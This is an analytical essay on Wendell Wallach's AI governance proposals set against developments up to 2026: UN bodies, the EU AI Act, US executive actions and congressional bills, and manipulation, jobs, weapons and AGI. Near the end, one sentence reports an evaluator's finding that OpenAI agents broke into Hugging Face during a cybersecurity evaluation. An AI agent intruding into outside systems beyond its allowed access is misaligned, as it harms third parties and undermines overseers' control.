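Wallach and his colleagues tried again after the rapid spread of generative AI. The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) had five parts, the most urgent being a Global AI Observatory. The observatory would publish an annual report and keep registries of harmful incidents, new applications, the history of AI systems, and the origins of their data and code. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) but wanted it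 to work much faster. The other four parts were a technical body to identify the most widely accepted standards, independent certification, free auditing tools, and a body with "limited enforcement powers".

The 2023 framework's inclusion of enforcement was a change from 2015, when Marchant and Wallach relied on credibility and sought companies as critical participants. Under the 2023 framework, companies would still provide tools and advice, but they would have no final say over the norms or their enforcement.

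The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a separate organisation from the Carnegie Council, observed that the search for a single global institution had faded and that many people now expected several overlapping ones. That strengthened the case for a coordinator, but it also meant more bodies protective of their own work. Wallach and Marchant had warned that such bodies would stay away from any committee they suspected of taking that work over.

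### What the United Nations built

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution passed that August, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Together, the two bodies do some of what Wallach and Marchant wanted a committee to do.

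| Wallach and Marchant's committee | The UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|
| Gathers the evidence in one place | The panel reviews existing research in a yearly report |
| Finds gaps and overlaps in existing rules | Neither body has this as a specific task, but the Dialogue discusses how different approaches fit together |
| Warns early of new problems | The panel can publish thematic briefs |
| Scores governance programmes | No provision |
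| Brings all the stakeholders together | The Dialogue does this for up to two days a year |
| Brokers agreements to fill gaps | The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will seek "common understandings" among governments |
| Recommends remedies | The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive" |
| Helps others to enforce soft law | No provision |

The Dialogue was at least as inclusive as anything Wallach had planned. In Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, the Dialogue's co-chair Egriselda López calls it the first UN platform for discussing AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes all 193 member states as taking part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations among more than 3,000 participants.

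The panel is further from Wallach's idea. Like the committees of the US National Research Council, which Marchant and Wallach had contrasted with their own proposal, it is a small group of experts that writes a report and leaves other people to decide what to do about it. Nobody at the UN has the job of getting companies, insurers and ministries to close the gaps identified in the report. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to provide support "within existing resources" and invites donations for the rest. It also excludes military AI from the work of both bodies.

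The UN tried to limit companies' involvement, whereas Marchant and Wallach would have included them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments widely agree the panel should be independent of big technology firms. Yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such firms in the United States. The UN also has little influence over the places where companies build the most advanced systems. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are still concentrated mainly in the United States and China.

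Wallach says in the interview that he advised an earlier UN panel on digital cooperation, which drew on his research and recommended a "network of networks". Kaspersen and Wallach also submitted their framework to the UN's technology envoy in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). But other people were proposing similar bodies, and according to the resolution, the later panel and the Dialogue come from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Nothing in the resolution shows that its drafters took either idea from Wallach.

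### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules say that a company will keep a voluntary promise only while doing so costs it little. Marchant concedes much of this. He writes that guidelines work best when companies gain from following them, for instance because their products then work with other companies' products. He says it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that cut their profits, such as a rule against using AI to manipulate people. Social media companies faced that conflict, so soft law is likely to be weak in the case Wallach uses to show the need for early rules.

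Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant reviewed 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure is generous, because staff training or a budget could count as a mechanism, as their OECD article *Soft law 2.0* shows. About four-fifths of the programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies. A programme with no published mechanism may still change what people do, so the count doesn't show how many programmes failed. At the 2021 online congress, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said her group had compared 30 countries' commitments on AI with what their public bodies did, and found a significant gap.

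The European Union chose hard law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amendment has postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six years after the Act was proposed, a delay that illustrates the pacing problem.

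The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the amendment. Hard law can evidently take effect quickly when the harm is obvious and few people will defend the product. Regulators need much longer to decide what makes hiring software safe, and they need technical standards, a form of soft law, to do it.

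The United States has relied more on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

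The accord has named companies, outside auditors and dates, which makes it more specific than most of the programmes Gutierrez and Marchant counted. It is too early to say whether the companies will comply. If one of them hired no auditor, the FTC could in principle treat the broken promise as deception, as Wallach and Marchant suggested. But the commission would have to choose to bring a case and show that the promise had misled consumers, and it could not order a company to make a stronger promise.

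Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen agree in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that AI needs international hard law with real enforcement and that a treaty would be preferable, but they argue that the world can't wait for one. They think only the enforcement body in the 2023 framework would need a treaty, so people could start on the other four parts immediately. Soft law can also prepare the way for a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when the UN adopted it in 1948, but states later wrote many of its principles into treaties.

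This is a good answer to anyone who would do nothing until there is a treaty. It is a weaker argument against national laws, because a parliament can pass one without waiting for China or the United States to agree. Soft law can also delay hard law. Gutierrez and Marchant note that companies often adopt it to avoid stricter rules, as video game publishers did when they created their own ratings system.

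Marchant and Wallach had hoped to use that motive. Their committee would threaten to recommend laws that were more bureaucratic and harder to adapt if an industry didn't regulate itself. The threat works only if the industry believes that legislators will act. Wallach's other ways of enforcing soft law also depend on hard law. For example, an insurer worries about an untested hospital system because a court can make the hospital pay.

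## Which AI risks governments should act on

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Wallach talked mostly about harms already visible in 2019: online manipulation, job losses, and weapons that choose their own targets. He thought governments had little to do about AGI for now.

### Manipulation and digital literacy

Wallach believed that AI was giving more and more power to people who want to steer what others buy or how they vote. He described a system in which sensors monitor a person in real time, software recognises her face and estimates her mood, and a database records what she has liked and done before. The system then sends her the signals most likely to work on her known weaknesses. It might learn, for example, that she spends money she regrets when she is tired and lonely, and offer her a loan at midnight when she looks both. Perry compared such weaknesses to software bugs,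 which machine learning can find and exploit.

Wallach's main remedy was digital literacy, taught from primary school onwards. He was encountering about one new scam a week by phone or email, and he wanted people to know when to check before giving away sensitive information. Perry doubted that schools could change fast enough, but noted that many young people had grown up online. Wallach said it would be fine if youth culture taught them 90% of what they needed, but he still wanted someone to find out who was missing those lessons and how people would learn the other 10%.

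Such lessons prepare people better for scams than for the system Wallach feared. A scam usually makes a claim its target can check, such as that someone has broken into her bank account. The midnight loan may be genuine, so she would have to notice what was happening to her own judgement. Wallach wanted people to learn to recognise and defuse such pressures, but he had meditated for fifty years, and a school has only a few hours a week to teach this.

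Later research suggests that the personal database may matter less than Wallach thought, at least in politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to the person made little difference. Models persuaded more people when researchers trained them to persuade or told them to pack their answers with information, but the same methods made the models less accurate. A habit of checking facts would help people guard against those inaccuracies. However, none of the models monitored people's facial expressions or timed their arguments to when a person might be most receptive.

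Governments can also ban some of this. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. These bans protect people who can't tell that a system is manipulating them, although a regulator would still have to show that the midnight offer distorted someone's judgement and was likely to hurt her.

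### Truck drivers and other workers

Wallach asked whether governments could slow the disruption to jobs, using long-haul trucking as his example. He expected driverless trucks to handle motorways before city streets, so a person might still drive the last few miles. He put the number of long-haul drivers in the United States at 1.7 million. If machines replaced them all over ten years, about 14,000 would lose their jobs every month. The country would need that many suitable new jobs each month for them, on top of those for young people starting work and others displaced by automation. Wallach didn't believe this would happen. He imagined truckers parking across the interstates and daring the government to move them.

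The division is correct, but 1.7 million is much too high. It is close to the total number of heavy-truck drivers in the country, many of whom work locally. His scenario also keeps people for the last few miles. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in *Driverless?* (2018) that automation put about 294,000 long-distance jobs at high risk. Spread over ten years, that is about 2,450 jobs a month. American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, so the economy could probably absorb the loss, though a 58-year-old driver in a small town might not find other work.

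The change has also started slowly. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. By October it had reported 100,000 driverless miles, roughly what one long-haul trucker drives in a year. It planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks on the road in 2026. Even if each truck did the work of two people, the fleet would replace only as many drivers as Wallach calculated would be replaced in a few days. He gave no starting date, so the slow start doesn't prove him wrong, but it does give governments longer to prepare.

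In Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), Wallach admitted he had not expected technological unemployment to arrive so dramatically that writers could no longer make a living. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (The Budget Lab at Yale, October 2025) found no discernible disruption across the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true because young programmers are a small part of the workforce.

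Wallach suggested a sliding tax on company profits, with a high rate for companies that cut their workforce sharply and a lower one for those that add jobs. He wanted to stop rewarding companies that fire 10,000 people for a small gain in efficiency, but he wasn't sure how a country could do it. His tax would miss some of the companies he had in mind. If a start-up with a driverless fleet took a haulier's customers and the haulier dismissed 5,000 drivers as a result, the haulier would pay the high rate. The start-up would pay the low rate because it had never employed a driver and had just hired 200 engineers. The tax also counts only jobs, so it would fall just as heavily on automation that brought large benefits.

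The money could help to pay for what Wallach called "UBI plus plus plus", a universal basic income paid to people for serving society. An aspiring actor might take Shakespeare into schools, and someone else might go back to college to prepare for a new job. For people who need an ordinary job, the government would create work that involves personal contact. Wallach suggested that recipients might choose their own service and that perhaps nobody would supervise them. Without supervision, the scheme would differ from a plain basic income mainly in what people felt they owed in return. If officials did check, they would have to decide whether poorly done service counted.

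Neither idea would do much for poorer countries, which Wallach expected to suffer most. He warned that technological unemployment alone could undermine the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. He later told Carnegie Council about a lunch at a UN conference in Geneva where a company vice-president promised trillions of dollars from AI. Wallach stood up and said the trillions meant nothing unless a significant portion reached the neediest.

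### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Wallach wanted to ask, before anyone built one, what the machine would have to understand and therefore how closely a person would have to control it. By 2019 he thought most of the world had come to consider these weapons a bad idea. But security officials kept telling their governments that the weapons were necessary, so there was no treaty.

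That is still a fair description. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a follow-up in a General Assembly committee, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The convention's expert group had until the review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement.

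Most of Wallach's ways of enforcing soft law, such as withholding liability insurance or publication in scientific journals, wouldn't work on an army, which needs neither. Military use of AI is the risk on his 2019 list that most clearly needs a treaty, but the countries whose participation matters most are among the least willing to sign one.

### Wallach on AGI, 2019 to 2026

Wallach told Perry that it was still highly speculative when AGI would appear and what it would look like. He therefore didn't consider it an issue for governments, beyond whether they should fund some of the research. He said they might also monitor thresholds, the advances that could lead to AGI, but he thought a strong community outside government was already doing so. He hoped to build on the work of groups such as the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI.

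Wallach wanted to prepare indirectly, by having countries build sound international mechanisms for today's AI that could later slow down a dangerous technology or guide a useful one. He conceded that this was wishful thinking for the moment. He still warned audiences that people might be inventing the human species out of existence, and his talks often included a slide of two robots kneeling over a human corpse. Perry pointed out that the robots must have more power than humanity, and that governments might want such power for themselves. Wallach agreed that talking to governments was complicated, and said that autonomous weapons raised the same problem.

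Five years later, he described himself in Byford and Wallach as a "friendly skeptic" about AGI. Superintelligence worried him less than people who overrate a limited system and let it make critical decisions. He had also heard many predictions that failed. He told the Carnegie Council about a conference 23 years earlier where everyone seemed to expect tiny machines to repair cells in the bloodstream within a decade.

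Wallach had become much more pessimistic about the people in charge. He said that companies confused legislators and paid for their campaigns, so companies would probably control who and what got regulated. He had heard both American and Chinese officials call for strong international rules, but what he knew of how they behaved in private made him doubt they meant it. He told Byford that he saw neither the will nor the governance to manage these technologies, and that change might not come until after a major tragedy.

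*A Dangerous Master Revisited*, a more recent podcast with Wallach from UN Library & Archives Geneva, is about the urgent need for oversight. Its published summary doesn't mention AGI, so there is no good evidence that he now expects AGI soon. But he no longer seems willing to leave the monitoring to OpenAI.

### The case for binding powers

The Collingridge dilemma is a good argument against waiting to act until AGI takes shape. People managed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons late, but they might not get a second chance to control a system more capable than they are.

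Governments also need years to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties. A January 2026 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future argues that global governance of AGI will be so complex and difficult that work on it has to start now. Competition makes it harder for companies to hold back voluntarily. If a company's tests show that its next model is dangerous and it stops by itself, a rival two months behind can take the lead and build a similar model anyway. A law could stop both companies, at least if they operate in the same country.

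Some people want to go further, and the Future of Life Institute has since organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, debated the idea with Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also raises the worry that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power.

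Ball's position is close to the one Wallach took in 2019. Ball takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence is coming soon, but he thinks most proposals for governing it are premature. He prefers measures that people are unlikely to regret whatever happens, such as those that reduce catastrophic risks and also make ordinary products more reliable. This approach is sensible under uncertainty, but measures mild enough to be acceptable in every scenario may be too weak if the worst one occurs.

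### What Washington did in 2026

The Trump administration acted before Congress had passed legislation. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system.

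Two legal commentators criticized the order a few days before the withdrawal. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided the basic structure for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The government soon compelled a company to act without any mandatory scheme, which supported Heath's objection.

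The framework remained secret. In October, Conner wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Joe Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explained that the campaign group Protect Democracy had already sued for information about it. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation.

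Wallach had not expected governments to have this much to do before AGI arrived, but they turned out to have strong powers already and a reason to use them. However, a company can't comply with rules it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials withdrew a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. Supporters of binding law can reasonably argue that a statute would fix both problems.

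Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
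- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

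Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even the most ambitious of these bills would suffer from the pacing problem.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for several similar powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

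Wallach had made much the same charge against the industry in 2024. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small rival can't, so it might gain from the rules. But the waiting period and the power to block training would hold back the leading companies most, including Anthropic. A legislature could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by writing the thresholds itself and applying them only to the largest developers.

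Amodei's plan also covers work inside the laboratories, which a rule about releases alone would miss. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on how society adapts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They want institutional reform, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient hospital, for instance, can keep treating patients from paper records after an attack disables its computers.

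Resilience is close to Wallach's wish for general mechanisms, and it likewise doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. A hospital under cyberattack needs its paper records whether the attacker is a superintelligence or a teenage hacker. Resilience is less useful against a harm that nobody can recover from, which is what supporters of binding powers fear most. A government could pay for backups and also give a regulator the power to block dangerous models, since the two policies are largely independent, although they compete for money and attention.

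The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly is weakest for the AI companies themselves. A haulier has to buy new trucks, persuade its insurer and retrain its depot staff before automation changes much, while a laboratory that uses its newest model to help design the next one has far fewer people to persuade. Kapoor and his colleagues take automated AI research seriously, though they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. If automated research speeds up progress sharply, hospitals and schools will have less time to adapt, and a waiting period like Amodei's would restore some of that time.
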